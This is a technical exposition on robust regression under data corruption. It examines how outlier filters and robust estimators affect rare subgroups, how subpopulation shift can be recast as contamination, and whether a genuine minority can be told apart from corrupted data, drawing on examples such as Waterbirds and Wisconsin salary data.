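The quantum entropy filter scores points in many directions at once instead of only the one with the largest variance. Both original versions assume far more points than dimensions. They start discarding points when the largest variance exceeds 1.69, but with 500 points in 500 dimensions the largest variance of clean data is about 4, so the filters keep discarding clean points until hardly any are left. The corrected threshold accounts for the sample size, and the resulting errors are close to those of averaging only the clean points, about 1.05 and 1.67.

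A clean model that is too narrow has the same effect with real data. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences in which "field" means a piece of land and 400 in which it means an area of study, and used four language models to turn each use of the word into a vector. They treated one meaning as clean and mixed in the other as corruption, up to 45%. The quantum entropy filter, with a rule that stops it after it has discarded twice the expected share of false points, came close to the average of the clean meaning in all four models. The eigenvalue filter failed badly, and did worse than the plain average even when all the sentences used the same meaning. Swapping the two meanings gave nearly identical results. Both meanings are correct English, and the filter was supposed to remove one of them only because the experimenters had chosen the other as clean.

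Anderson and Phillips also tested a clean population of three equally large Gaussian groups, centred at −1, 0 and 1 in every coordinate, with false points centred at 2. The eigenvalue filter got much worse as the corruption rate rose, which did not happen with a single Gaussian group. They suggest that the filter may have discarded one of the three groups completely, though they did not check which points it removed. The clean data alone would probably trigger the filter, because in 500 dimensions, after their rescaling, the calculated variance along the line through the three centres is about 200, while the corrected threshold for 500 points is about 6.

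## From average error to the error of each group

A filter can discard a whole group without harming its members if the remaining data lead to the same line, but if the group follows a different line, the fitted line is wrong for them. An error bound for the whole population therefore applies to a group only if the group shares the population's line, and even then the bound is weaker for the group.

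### A tempting argument

The case for trusting the bound on every group looks simple:

1. The estimator is near-optimal on the clean population.
2. Every group is part of the clean population.
3. The estimator is therefore near-optimal on every group.

The theorems establish step 1 under their assumptions, and step 2 is true by definition because the clean population is a mixture of its groups. Step 3 does not follow, for two reasons. First, a large error in a small group barely changes the average. Second, "near-optimal" in step 1 is relative to the best line for the population, whereas in step 3 it is relative to the best line for the group.

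Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, illustrate the second problem with a majority and a minority that need different decision boundaries. The linear classifier with the lowest average loss correctly classifies 97% of the majority but only 58% of the minority. Training to minimize the loss of the worse-off group instead gives 83% for the majority and 82% for the minority.

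Multi-group learning addresses the same gap. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, seek a single predictor whose loss on each group is close to the lowest loss that any function in a fixed class achieves on that group. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, point out that the best functions for different groups typically disagree, so the predictor generally has to come from outside the class.

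### When all groups share β

Suppose that every group follows y = ⟨β, x⟩ + noise with the same β, though the groups may differ in their inputs and in the size of their noise. Let Σ be the matrix E[xxᵀ] for the whole population, which is the covariance when the inputs have mean zero, and let Σ_g be the same matrix for a group of weight p. Then Σ is p times Σ_g plus 1 − p times the matrix for everybody else. The second part can only add variation, so Σ is at least pΣ_g in every direction, and

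(β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ_g (β̂ − β) ≤ (1/p) · (β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ (β̂ − β).

The left side is the group's excess risk, and the right side is the average excess risk divided by p. Because β is also the best vector for the group, the left side compares the estimator with the group's own optimum, as step 3 requires. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) uses the same division by p for classifiers.

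At σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the recovery bound σε log(1/ε) allows a prediction error of 0.015 if its hidden constant is 1. Squaring this gives an average excess risk of 0.00022, on top of 0.01 from the noise. The excess risk can be 20 times the average in a group that makes up 5% of the population, and 100 times the average in a 1% group.

The factor 1/p applies in full only if the whole mistake lies in a direction in which nobody outside the group varies. Hypercontractivity limits how much of the variation a small group can hold, and the factor is then C/√p, as calculated earlier. If the whole population is Gaussian, the worst possible group consists of the people furthest out in the direction of the mistake, and the factor is smaller still. The next table gives the highest risk each assumption allows when the average excess is 0.00022.

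| Inputs of the whole population | Factor for a 5% group | Risk of that group | Factor for a 1% group | Risk of that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 20 | 0.0145 | 100 | 0.032 |
| hypercontractive, C² = 3 | 7.7 | 0.0117 | 17 | 0.0139 |
| Gaussian | 5.6 | 0.0113 | 8.4 | 0.0119 |

The recovery bound assumes Gaussian inputs, so the last row applies to it directly. A group whose inputs follow the same distribution as everyone else's has a factor of 1.

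Fitting the group on its own would be riskier. At ε = 0.01, an adversary who uses the whole budget on a group that makes up 5% of the data corrupts 20% of that group's examples. The rest of the data is then clean, and it still determines β as long as its inputs vary in the same directions as the group's.

Without corruption, more data can offset the factor 1/p. Sun and colleagues bound the excess risk on each group by a quantity that depends, apart from logarithmic factors, on the number of examples from that group, so the bound for a 1% group in a sample of 10,000 is based on about 100 examples. Okoroafor's general algorithm needs about 10,000 times as many examples to reach a given accuracy on every 1% group as on the whole population. This falls to 100 times as many if each input belongs to only a few groups and the algorithm can list them. With corruption at a fixed ε, no amount of data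 brings the average prediction error below order σε, so a group bound derived from the average error cannot fall below order σε/√p.

A shared β also means that the groups do not need different regression vectors. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that if the noise is symmetric with a single peak, β is optimal even for the worst reweighting of the population, because at every input any other vector makes large errors at least as likely. A group with noisier labels will still have a higher risk, but no linear function could lower it.

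### When groups have different slopes

Now let a group have its own vector β_g and its own noise level σ_g. Its risk is

σ_g² + (β̂ − β_g)ᵀ Σ_g (β̂ − β_g),

whereas the theorems limit the distance from β̂ to β, the target for the whole population. Even a perfect estimator, with β̂ = β, keeps the gap between β and β_g. In the opposite-slope example this gap is 1.9 if both groups count as clean and 2 if the minority counts as corruption. A perfect estimator thus has a minority risk of 3.62 or 4.01, while the minority's own line has a risk of 0.01.

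The least-squares target of 0.90 is the weighted average of the two slopes. Duchi and Namkoong state this formula for groups whose covariances may differ, but it is exact only if the covariances are equal. In general, groups with larger inputs get more weight. If the minority's inputs had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the target would be 0.36.

Dividing the average excess risk by p no longer bounds the excess risk of each group. If an adversary deletes the minority and the slope becomes 1, the average risk rises by 0.01, as calculated earlier. Dividing this by 0.05 gives a bound of 0.20 on the rise in the minority's risk, but that risk rises by 0.39. The bound fails because the majority's excess risk is negative. Its risk falls by 0.01, which offsets about half of the minority's contribution to the average.

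The algebra shows why the average misses most of the damage. Moving from β to β̂ changes the group's risk by

(β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ_g (β̂ − β) + 2(β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ_g (β − β_g).

The first term is 0.01 for both groups. The second is 0.38 for the minority and −0.02 for the majority, so with weights of 5% and 95% their weighted average is exactly zero. This holds in any population because β minimizes the average risk. The average excess risk therefore contains only the first term, even though the second can be many times larger in a small group.

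Dividing by p still works for the risk itself. Because squared errors are never negative, a group's risk is at most the average risk divided by p, whatever the group's slope. For the minority, this bound is 0.20/0.05 = 4.0, close to the actual 3.62. The bound is valid but of little use, because the average risk already includes the disagreement between the groups.

The same inequality shows how large a group must be to guarantee that a fitted line's error on it is acceptable. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) studies the smallest sub-population size over which a model can guarantee a chosen level of performance. Duchi and Namkoong define the worst sub-population of size α as the part of the data, of weight at least α, with the highest expected loss. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 1.01, the risk of predicting 0 for everybody. For the slope of 0.90,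 dividing 0.20 by 1.01 shows that every group making up at least 20% of the population meets this level. A direct calculation with Gaussian inputs and noise gives 19%. This check needs no group labels, but it needs clean data, because false examples with large errors would make up the worst sub-population.

Least squares does worse on rarer groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* includes a proof that, if training minimizes the average risk, the minority's risk minus the majority's never shrinks as the majority's share grows. The proof is for classification with a misleading feature, but it uses only the fact that each predictor is optimal for its own mix of groups, so it also holds for regression. In the opposite-slope example, the difference is 2.4 for a 20% minority, 3.6 for a 5% minority and 3.92 for a 1%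 minority.

When the inputs reveal the group, a more flexible model can fit every group well. In a simulation by Duchi and Namkoong, labels follow one linear rule, except that the 5% of examples whose first input exceeds 1.645 have an extra slope of 1 on that input. A single line fitted by least squares includes only 0.22 of the extra slope, which leaves the rare group with an excess risk of about 2.7. A line with half of the extra slope would reduce that to 1.1 but increase the error on the other examples. A model with a separate slope beyond 1.645 would fit both groups. Multi-group learning assumes that group membership depends on the inputs, so the predictor can treat the groups differently. It cannot help in the opposite-slope example, where x does not reveal the group.

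If the data record group membership, an analyst can tell which case applies by fitting each group separately. Słowik and Bottou recommend doing this before any robust training, because no single model of the same type can have lower error on a group than that group's own fit. A group with high error even in its own fit has noisy labels or the wrong type of model. In the opposite-slope example, each separate fit has a risk of 0.01, while the best compromise has a worst-group risk of 1.01, so the extra risk comes entirely from the disagreement between the groups.

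### Reading the shift as corruption

Sub-population shifts and adversaries both change the data distribution. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) describes robust statistics as traditionally concerned with perturbations in total variation distance, and a change in group weights is also such a perturbation. An analyst could therefore treat the future population as the clean one and the training data as a corrupted sample from it.

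Suppose the minority's weight will rise from 5% to 10%. A sample of 1,000 from the future population would contain about 100 minority members. Replacing 50 of them with majority members gives a typical training sample, so the shift amounts to 5% corruption. In general, when there are two groups and the weight of one changes from p to q, the shift amounts to a corruption of at most |q − p|. With more groups, the bound is half the sum of the absolute changes in weight.

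The adversary in this reading must be able to delete points. The strong contamination model that Diakonikolas and colleagues use allows this, but Huber contamination does not. If a group's weight grows from p to q, the training population can be a Huber-contaminated version of the future one only if ε is at least 1 − p/q, which is 50% when the weight doubles. A guarantee that holds only under Huber contamination therefore gives almost no protection against the growth of a rare group.

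The next table applies the reading to the opposite-slope example. The training data have a 5% minority and no false examples.

| Minority weight in use | Equivalent corruption rate | Lowest possible average risk | Risk at slope 0.90 | Risk at slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.01 | 1.82 | 2.01 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 3.62 | 4.01 |

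The theory for small ε covers a shift to 10%. The bound of Bakshi and Prasad for arbitrary noise allows an excess risk of about ε · opt, here 0.05 × 0.37 ≈ 0.02. The slope of 0.90 satisfies it with a constant of 1, and the slope of 1 with a constant slightly above 2. Both are close to the best line for the new mix, but that line has a risk of 0.37, up from 0.20 before the shift. The minority's risk is the same as before the shift.

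The proof by Bakshi and Prasad explains why a small shift can move the best line only by a limited amount. It compares the best lines for two populations that differ in an ε share of their members. In each population, the average of residual times input is zero for that population's best line. The two lines can therefore differ only because of the members the populations do not share, and hypercontractivity limits how much an ε share can contribute. In the example, the best slope moves from 0.90 to 0.80, a change of 0.10. With a constant of 1, the bound on this change would be 0.24.

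Klivans and colleagues prove their comparison between clean and chosen data for any two populations that are close in total variation, so it also covers a shift. The future population, which the analyst has not seen, must then satisfy the hypercontractivity condition. With Gaussian inputs, the comparison holds for corruption up to 6.75%, so the minority could grow from 5% to at most 11.75%. If another 5% of the training data are false, only 1.75 percentage points of this allowance remain, and the minority can grow only to 6.75%. The limit is much tighter for a minority that is the only group to vary in some direction, as in the hidden-direction example. Its weight can then grow by only about a quarter, for instance from 1% to 1.25%.

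Even within these limits, the bound can be useless. For the slope of 0.90 and a shift to 10%, with the best line for the new mix as the reference, the inequality limits the average risk to about 25. The actual risk is 0.38, and predicting 0 for everybody gives 1.01. The bound is loose because the inequality has to cover the worst replacement of 5% of the data, whereas a shift changes only the proportions of the groups and leaves the distribution within each group unchanged. An analyst who knows the group risks can calculate the exact increase as (q − p) × (minority risk − majority risk) = 0.05 × 3.60 = 0.18.

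Treating the shift as corruption can also make the fit worse. To claim protection against a 5-point shift, the analyst has to run the estimator with ε of at least 0.05. With that setting, a filter or a subset search may discard 5% of the data. In this example, the obvious 5% to discard is the minority, even though the analyst is preparing for it to grow. If it is discarded, the slope becomes 1 and the risk after the shift is 0.41, compared with 0.38 for ordinary least squares. Li and colleagues avoid this with a method that treats contamination and distribution shift as separate problems.

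If the minority grows from 5% of the training population to 20% of the future one, the corruption rate is 15%, which exceeds the 6.75% limit. Other theorems leave their thresholds unspecified, so we cannot tell whether they cover this rate. Above a rate of one half, which corresponds to a minority share of 55%, no estimator that returns a single answer can have a guarantee. A shift to the minority alone would need ε = 0.95. At that rate, the same training data are compatible with a future population in which everybody follows y = x and with one in which everybody follows y = −x, and no slope is accurate for both. Methods for corruption above one half return a list of candidates instead.

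Realistic shifts can correspond to high corruption rates. A simulation in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* has two majority groups with 45% of the training data each and two minority groups with 5% each, while all four have 25% at test time. This shift corresponds to a corruption rate of 40%. With this training mix, the pretrained model TabPFN had an average accuracy of about 66% across the groups but only about 31% in the worst group.

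### Which guarantees survive a shift

Suppose the group weights change from p_g to q_g, and let R be the largest ratio q_g/p_g over all groups. R is 2 if a 5% minority grows to 10%, and 20 if it becomes the whole population.

If all groups share β, a shift of any size multiplies the bound on the excess risk by at most R because, as with a single group, the new Σ is at most R times the old one in every direction. With the earlier excess of 0.00022, a shift from 5% to 20% has R = 4, so the average risk rises from 0.0102 to at most 0.0109 if the noise is equal in all groups. The bound holds even if 15% corruption is too much for the estimator, because the shift happens after training and the training data stay within the corruption rate that the theorem covers.

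If the groups have different slopes, the best-fit bound holds only as a comparison with the best line for the new mix of groups. This requires that the true corruption rate plus the change in group weights stays below the estimator's threshold, that the analyst sets ε high enough to include both, and that the new population satisfies the assumptions on inputs and residuals. Even then, the bound applies to the average error over the new mix, not to the error of any single group.

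For larger shifts with different slopes, the only remaining limit is that the risk can grow by at most a factor of R. In the opposite-slope example with a slope of 0.90, this limit is 0.80 for a shift to 20% minority, where the actual risk is 0.74, and 4.0 for a shift to the minority alone, where the actual risk is 3.62. The limit holds for any fixed predictor, robust or not, and is almost exact here because the minority already accounts for 0.18 of the average risk of 0.20.

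## Whether a rare group can be told from corrupted data

If 5% of the points lie near the line y = −x, an analyst cannot tell from the values of x and y alone whether those points are valid or false, no matter how many examples the analyst collects. The model should ignore the points if they are false, but it should predict well for the people they describe if they are valid, since those people's share of the population may grow.

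### Two descriptions of the same data

In the opposite-slope example, let the majority have distribution M and the minority have distribution m. The data follow 0.95M + 0.05m if both groups are genuine, and also if the clean population is M alone and Huber contamination adds m. Every possible dataset therefore has the same probability under both descriptions.

When a genuine minority and corrupted data produce datasets with the same distribution, no statistical test can tell them apart, because a test's result depends only on the dataset. A test with a 95% chance of accepting a genuine minority also has a 95% chance of accepting a false one. More data would help only if the two distributions differed.

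The best slope for average risk is 0.90 if the minority is genuine and 1 if it is false, so any estimator is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. An error of this size has little effect on average risk, as the earlier figures of 0.20 and 0.21 show. The uncertainty matters far more to an analyst who wants the lowest worst-group risk, because the best slope is then 0 if the minority is genuine and 1 if it is false. A compromise slope of 0.5 has a worst-group risk of 2.26 if the minority is genuine. If it is false, the only real group has a risk of 0.26, compared with 0.01 at a slope of 1.

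Knowing the exact corruption rate does not help. In their paper on contaminated responses, Diakonikolas and colleagues use a general rule that two clean distributions can produce identical data at contamination rate ε whenever their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is 5.26% at ε = 0.05. Even if the analyst knows that exactly 5% of the data are false, the clean population could have a 5.26% minority, with false examples that happen to lie on y = x, or no minority, or any share in between. The target slope could therefore be anywhere from 0.895 to 1.

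Each additional rare group doubles the number of possible descriptions of the data. If five groups, each 1% of the data, have different slopes, each group may be genuine or false, which gives 32 descriptions, none of which requires more than 5% corruption. Kim and colleagues place unlabelled groups and outliers in one training sample, so their setting has the same ambiguity for any group small enough to be contamination.

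The argument assumes that false examples can look exactly like a real group, that the analyst has only individual pairs of x and y, and that the group is no larger than the corruption rate allows. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

### Clustering the gradients

Many real errors, such as mistyped labels and blurred photographs, tend to differ from one another, while the members of a group resemble one another. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) used this difference to develop Gradient Space Partitioning in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*. They wanted to resolve a conflict between methods that help unknown minorities by giving more weight to high-loss examples and methods that guard against outliers by discarding those examples. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues had called it an open question whether algorithms could be "both fair to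 unknown latent groups and robust" to outliers.

The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, by minimizing the average loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each training example, as Sever does.
3. Within each class, cluster the gradients with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. A point with at least a set number of neighbours within a set radius is a core point, and chains of neighbouring core points form a cluster. Points that belong to no cluster count as outliers.
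4. Discard the outliers, treat the clusters as groups and train a new model to minimize the largest group loss. This last stage is group DRO, the form of distributionally robust optimization that works with a list of groups.

In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its input vector, with a 1 appended for the intercept, multiplied by the prediction error. Examples that the model already classifies well have errors near zero, so their gradients are also near zero, while the gradients of misclassified examples keep the direction of their inputs. A well-classified majority that forms several clusters in the original inputs therefore forms a single cluster in the gradients, separate from a misclassified minority.

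Zeng and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The synthetic one has 1,000 points with two inputs, and its contaminated version has 5% of the labels flipped. In contaminated Waterbirds, they flipped 2% of the labels and blurred another 3% of the images or altered their colours. COMPAS, which records reoffending, and CivilComments, a set of online comments, are real data that probably already contain errors. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in percent. DORO, the method of Zhai and colleagues, sets aside the points with the highest loss, then gives more weight to the remaining high-loss points.

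| Data | Ordinary training | DORO | Gradient Space Partitioning | Group DRO with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, clean | 66.7 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Synthetic, contaminated | 53.3 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Waterbirds, clean | 60.8 | 58.9 | 68.5 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, contaminated | 52.5 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 85.5 |
| COMPAS | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.4 | 46.3 |
| CivilComments | 46.6 | 49.1 | 68.0 | 69.4 |

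The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters match the true groups, and is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. On clean Waterbirds, clustering the gradients scored 0.75, and clustering image features the same way scored 0.04. The scores were 0.55 and 0.30 on COMPAS, and 0.26 and 0.21 on CivilComments.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. All the synthetic accuracies are multiples of one fifteenth, so the worst group probably has 15 test points, which would make the gap between 80% and 53% a difference of four test points. The paper reports the same accuracies for Gradient Space Partitioning on contaminated Waterbirds and on CivilComments, 67.98% on the worst group and 90.04% on average. Another method's figures also match across the two datasets, which suggests a copying error in one of the columns. The Waterbirds index is 0.7453 both with and without contamination,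 which is surprising when 2% of the labels have changed. More accurate groups also did not always produce a better model. On contaminated Waterbirds, the method EIIL reached 70.6%, compared with 67.98% for Gradient Space Partitioning, although its groups matched the true ones no better than chance.

All of these tasks are classification. In the opposite-slope regression, the two groups' gradients are less clearly separated. If the model has an intercept, each gradient has two components, the residual times the input and the residual itself. At the least-squares slope of 0.90, the minority's gradients lie close to the curve (−1.9x², −1.9x), up to sign. This curve passes through the origin, where the majority's gradients are concentrated. DBSCAN would probably group the minority members with small inputs with the majority, and could discard the few with the largest inputs as outliers.

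Later methods also look for groups without group labels. *ProME*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), ranks the training examples by how much better they match the typical example of their own class than that of the other class, splits them at the median, and trains for a model that works equally well on both halves. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) divides the data into easy and hard branches. On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82.2% of the landbirds photographed on water and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land, while the easy branches kept about 90% of the two majority groups. If these rates hold for the training set, the majority groups are so much larger that they still outnumber the minority groups in the hard branches. For landbirds, the hard branch would hold about 150 minority images and up to 270 majority ones. Searching for hard examples does not by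 itself separate a hard group from mislabeled examples.

### Coherent errors

An adversary can submit false examples that resemble one another. On the opposite-slope data, for example, Huber contamination allows an attack in which the false points fit their line as closely as a genuine group would.

Coherent errors also arise without an adversary. The six false years in the Belgian telephone data are all wrong in the same way, and they form a larger group than the four valid giant stars in the star data. A database that stores refunds with the wrong sign turns y = x into y = −x for every refund.

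DBSCAN separates groups from outliers by size, using the number of neighbours a core point needs. Zeng and colleagues tried values from 10 to 100. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images, so at 70 or 100 it cannot form a cluster on its own. At 10, eleven nearly identical false images can form one. A lower setting therefore protects smaller groups but also lets in smaller attacks.

A false cluster mistaken for a real group does more damage under group DRO than in ordinary training, because group DRO treats it as it would a real group. In the opposite-slope example, false points on y = −x pull the least-squares slope to 0.90, which raises the majority's risk from 0.01 to 0.02. If the analyst accepts those points as a group and minimizes the worst-group risk, the slope falls to 0 and the majority's risk rises to 1.01.

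*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) proves that an efficient algorithm can accurately cluster a mixture, even with added adversarial data, if the distance between the groups' means is of order σ/√p, up to logarithms. Here σ bounds the spread within each group and p is the weight of the smallest group, so σ/√p is about 4.5σ for a 5% group. But a false cluster that is equally tight and distant looks just like another group. In one of the paper's examples, half the data are real and the other half are a shifted copy, so nothing in the data shows which half is real.

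### What group labels buy

Group labels let the analyst fit or weight each group separately. Wang and colleagues compare published methods with different access to these labels by their worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CivilComments and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The results come from different experimental protocols, so small differences between methods mean little.

| Group labels available | Worst-group accuracy, average of three datasets |
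|---|---|
| none, ordinary training | 59.1% |
| none, inferred groups | 83.1% |
| validation data, for choosing a model | 76.3% to 82.1% |
| validation data, also for fitting | 80.9% to 87.0% |
| training data | 81.3% to 83.4% |

Labels on a separate validation set can thus be as useful as labels on all the training data. They help most when the training data contain few members of the group. Wang and colleagues refitted only the last layer of their trained network, using data balanced between the groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.5% when they refitted on labelled validation data and 73.8% when they used labelled training data, whose smallest group has 56 images. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the accuracies were 89.4% and 87.6%.

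Group labels can distinguish a rare group from corrupted data only if the analyst has reason to trust them, because an adversary who can invent x and y can also invent the label. Even when the labels are correct, fitting a small group separately remains risky, because an adversary can concentrate the corruption in that group.

### What a small trusted sample buys

Charikar and colleagues also study the case where the analyst has a few verified examples from the clean population alongside a large untrusted dataset. They expect about log m verified examples to be enough to choose among m candidate answers left by the untrusted data. This works when the candidates differ clearly on typical examples, as in the paper's half-and-half case.

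Detecting a rare group takes more trusted examples, because most trusted examples come from the majority. A random trusted sample must include at least one member of the group to show that the group exists. A 95% chance of this takes 59 examples for a 5% group and 299 for a 1% group. One member is usually enough in the opposite-slope example, since the two lines are 20 noise standard deviations apart at x = 1. Comparing the average errors of the slopes 0.90 and 1 is much less efficient. Their average risks differ by only 0.01, so it takes about 900 trusted examples for the difference to reach two standard errors.

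Checking the suspicious points directly takes even less work. Suppose an analyst picks ten of the points near y = −x at random and compares them with the original records. If all ten are correct, then at most 26% of such points are false, with 95% confidence. This check requires original records that the adversary cannot alter.

### What repeated observations and group size buy

Having several observations from the same person or source helps distinguish a rare group from corrupted data if errors affect each record independently. Suppose each of 1,000 people supplies two examples. If the minority is genuine, about 50 people have both points on y = −x, and nobody has one point on each line. If each record independently has a 5% chance of being false, only two or three people have both points on y = −x, while about 95 have one on each line. Points with x near zero fit both lines, so they don't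 help distinguish the two cases.

The contrast grows with batch size. If a hospital sends 20 records that all lie on y = −x, independent errors at a rate of 5% would produce this pattern with probability about 10⁻²⁶. But if one faulty instrument affects a whole hospital, or an adversary controls 5% of the hospitals, a hospital with corrupted records again looks like one with genuine records. Batches also help little if every hospital treats the same mix of groups and sees each patient once.

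A known minimum group size can settle the question without any further data. Under Huber contamination, false examples make up at most a share ε of the data, while a genuine group of weight p makes up (1 − ε)p, apart from sampling error. If every genuine group satisfies

p > ε/(1 − ε),

a coherent cluster that holds more than ε of the data must contain genuine members, and a smaller one must be false. At ε = 0.05 the minimum weight is 5.26%, the same threshold as in the rule of Diakonikolas and colleagues. Under strong contamination the adversary can also delete members, so a genuine group may shrink to p − ε and the condition becomes p > 2ε.

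A group above the threshold can still contain corrupted points. If the corruption rate is at most 3% and 5% of the data lie on y = −x, the minority's true weight is between 2.1% and 5.2%, and the best slope for the whole population is between 0.90 and 0.96. The smallest group in Waterbirds is 1.2% of the data, so the corruption rate would have to be below 1.2% to satisfy even the weaker condition.

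### What a known form of error buys

Analysts sometimes know what kind of error to expect. If the only errors are misplaced decimal points, a corrupted label is ten times too large or too small, so a point on y = −x must be genuine. If sign errors can occur, the point could be either genuine or corrupted.

Mean-shift contamination is the best-studied case of corruption with a known form. A clean observation is the true mean plus noise from a known distribution, and a corrupted one is an arbitrary other centre plus noise from the same distribution. The error in the estimated mean can approach zero as the sample grows, whereas under Huber contamination it cannot fall below order ε.

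Under mean-shift contamination, every observation, clean or corrupted, is a centre plus the same kind of noise. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) uses the characteristic function, which gives the strength of each frequency in a distribution. The characteristic function of the data is that of the noise multiplied by that of the centres. Dividing by the known characteristic function of the noise therefore recovers the distribution of the centres, which places weight at least 1 − ε on the true mean.

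The number of examples needed depends on how quickly the noise's characteristic function shrinks at high frequencies, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies sampling error. For Gaussian noise, d inputs and a target error t, it grows like d·e^((ε/t)²), up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1, the exponential factor is about 55 for an error of ε/2 and about 70 billion for an error of ε/5. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak, needs only about dε²/t⁴ examples. For some distributions, such as one with density proportional to (sin πx / πx)², the characteristic function is zero beyond a certain frequency, and no sample size is enough for a small error.

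Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, gave the first efficient algorithm for estimating the mean of Gaussian data with many dimensions. It computes a matrix of second moments in which distant points have very little weight, keeps the directions where this matrix is large, and repeats until few dimensions remain. It then searches the remaining space for the mean. The algorithm works with up to 49% false observations, without being given their share.

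Knowing the form of the errors lets an algorithm estimate the majority's mean more accurately, but it doesn't show whether a cluster is valid. Suppose 95% of the observations centre on 0 and 5% on 3. The algorithm returns a value close to 0 whether the 5% come from a faulty instrument or a real group, because the model assumes that only the most common centre is correct.

Regression has the same limitation when the inputs are correct and every label has the same chance ε of being false. For a single input variable, the paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues on contaminated responses uses median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute errors. It fits only the examples with large inputs, because a false label shifts the slope less there. In the opposite-slope data, ordinary median regression gives a slope of about 0.995, and restricting it to inputs beyond ±2 gives about 0.997. With more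 data and a higher cut-off, the slope approaches 1. The minority fits this contamination model exactly, so the method treats its labels as false even if they are genuine.

Assuming that data can go missing but never change protects the minority. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) studies samples in which an ε fraction of the observations are subject to an arbitrary rule that may hide them, depending on their values. Every observed point is then genuine, which rules out false examples on y = −x. Since the rule applies to only an ε fraction of the population, it cannot hide a whole group. If the minority makes up 5% of the observed data and ε = 0.05, its true share is between 4.75% and 5.26%. For Gaussian inputs and one true line, the paper gives an efficient estimator of β whose error approaches zero, though only about as fast as 1/√log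 n.

### Which groups the detectors flag

Outlier detectors look for rare points, so they may flag members of small groups even when their data are all correct. *FairOD* (2020) describes this in simulated data, where the minority's outlier scores rise as the majority grows relative to it.

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested the effect by simulating two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of true outliers. They then changed one group by deleting up to 80% of its members, inflating the variance of its measurements or altering some of its recorded features. All four detectors they tried treated the groups unequally under some of these changes, though the changes responsible differed between detectors. This included FairOD, which is trained with two penalties for unequal treatment. Ding and colleagues stress that unequal treatment need not come from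 bad data, because real groups also differ in density and variance. They also discuss masking, in which outliers escape detection because they lie close together. A detector can therefore flag a small group of valid points and miss a cluster of corrupted ones.

One paper reports less worrying results on real tables. *Picket* (2020) describes a filter for corrupted records and checks its fairness on two demographic datasets, Adult and Marketing. For most of the sensitive attributes, the minority and majority differed by less than 0.05 on the paper's measure of equal opportunity. Minorities here are people with less common values of one attribute, such as race or sex. Their records may otherwise look much like everyone else's, unlike those of a group with its own slope.

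Signals from training can pick out minorities far more sharply. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a detector that flags training examples by how sensitive they are to small perturbations once training has converged. On the Waterbirds training set it gave these results:

| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |
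| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |

Of the 462 flagged images, 169 (36.6%) belong to the two minority groups. The method gives flagged images more weight in a second round of training, so wrongly flagging a majority image does little harm. Deleting the flagged images as corrupted would remove about a tenth of the dataset and leave only 17 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

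Small groups are also more exposed to errors left in the data. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, calculate exactly how far false labels can move a single person's prediction. A least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. If up to k labels can each be wrong by at most Δ, the prediction can change by at most Δ times the sum of the k largest absolute weights. The prediction is certifiably robust if this maximum change is within a chosen limit.

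Meyer and colleagues set the limit at $2,000 for a model of salaries in Wisconsin. When 1% of the labels could be wrong by up to $4,000, 91.2% of the test predictions were robust, but when 4% could be, only 35.7% were.

Meyer and colleagues compared racial groups on a related task, in which least squares predicts an income category. In Wisconsin, where 92.7% of the records were of White people and 2.6% of Black people, predictions were robust much less often for Black people than for White people. Oregon, which also has few Black residents, showed a similar gap, while Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, where the data were more balanced, showed almost none. They suggest that better representation makes predictions more robust, but have not proved it.

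The same number of wrong labels should distort predictions more for a small group than for a large one. Suppose a simplified model uses 26,153 Wisconsin records to predict only the average salary of each group. Suppose also that 1% of the labels, about 262, are each wrong by $4,000 in the same direction. If all the errors fall on the 680 or so Black people in the data, their predicted salary moves by about $1,540, compared with $43 for the White majority if all the errors fall on them instead.

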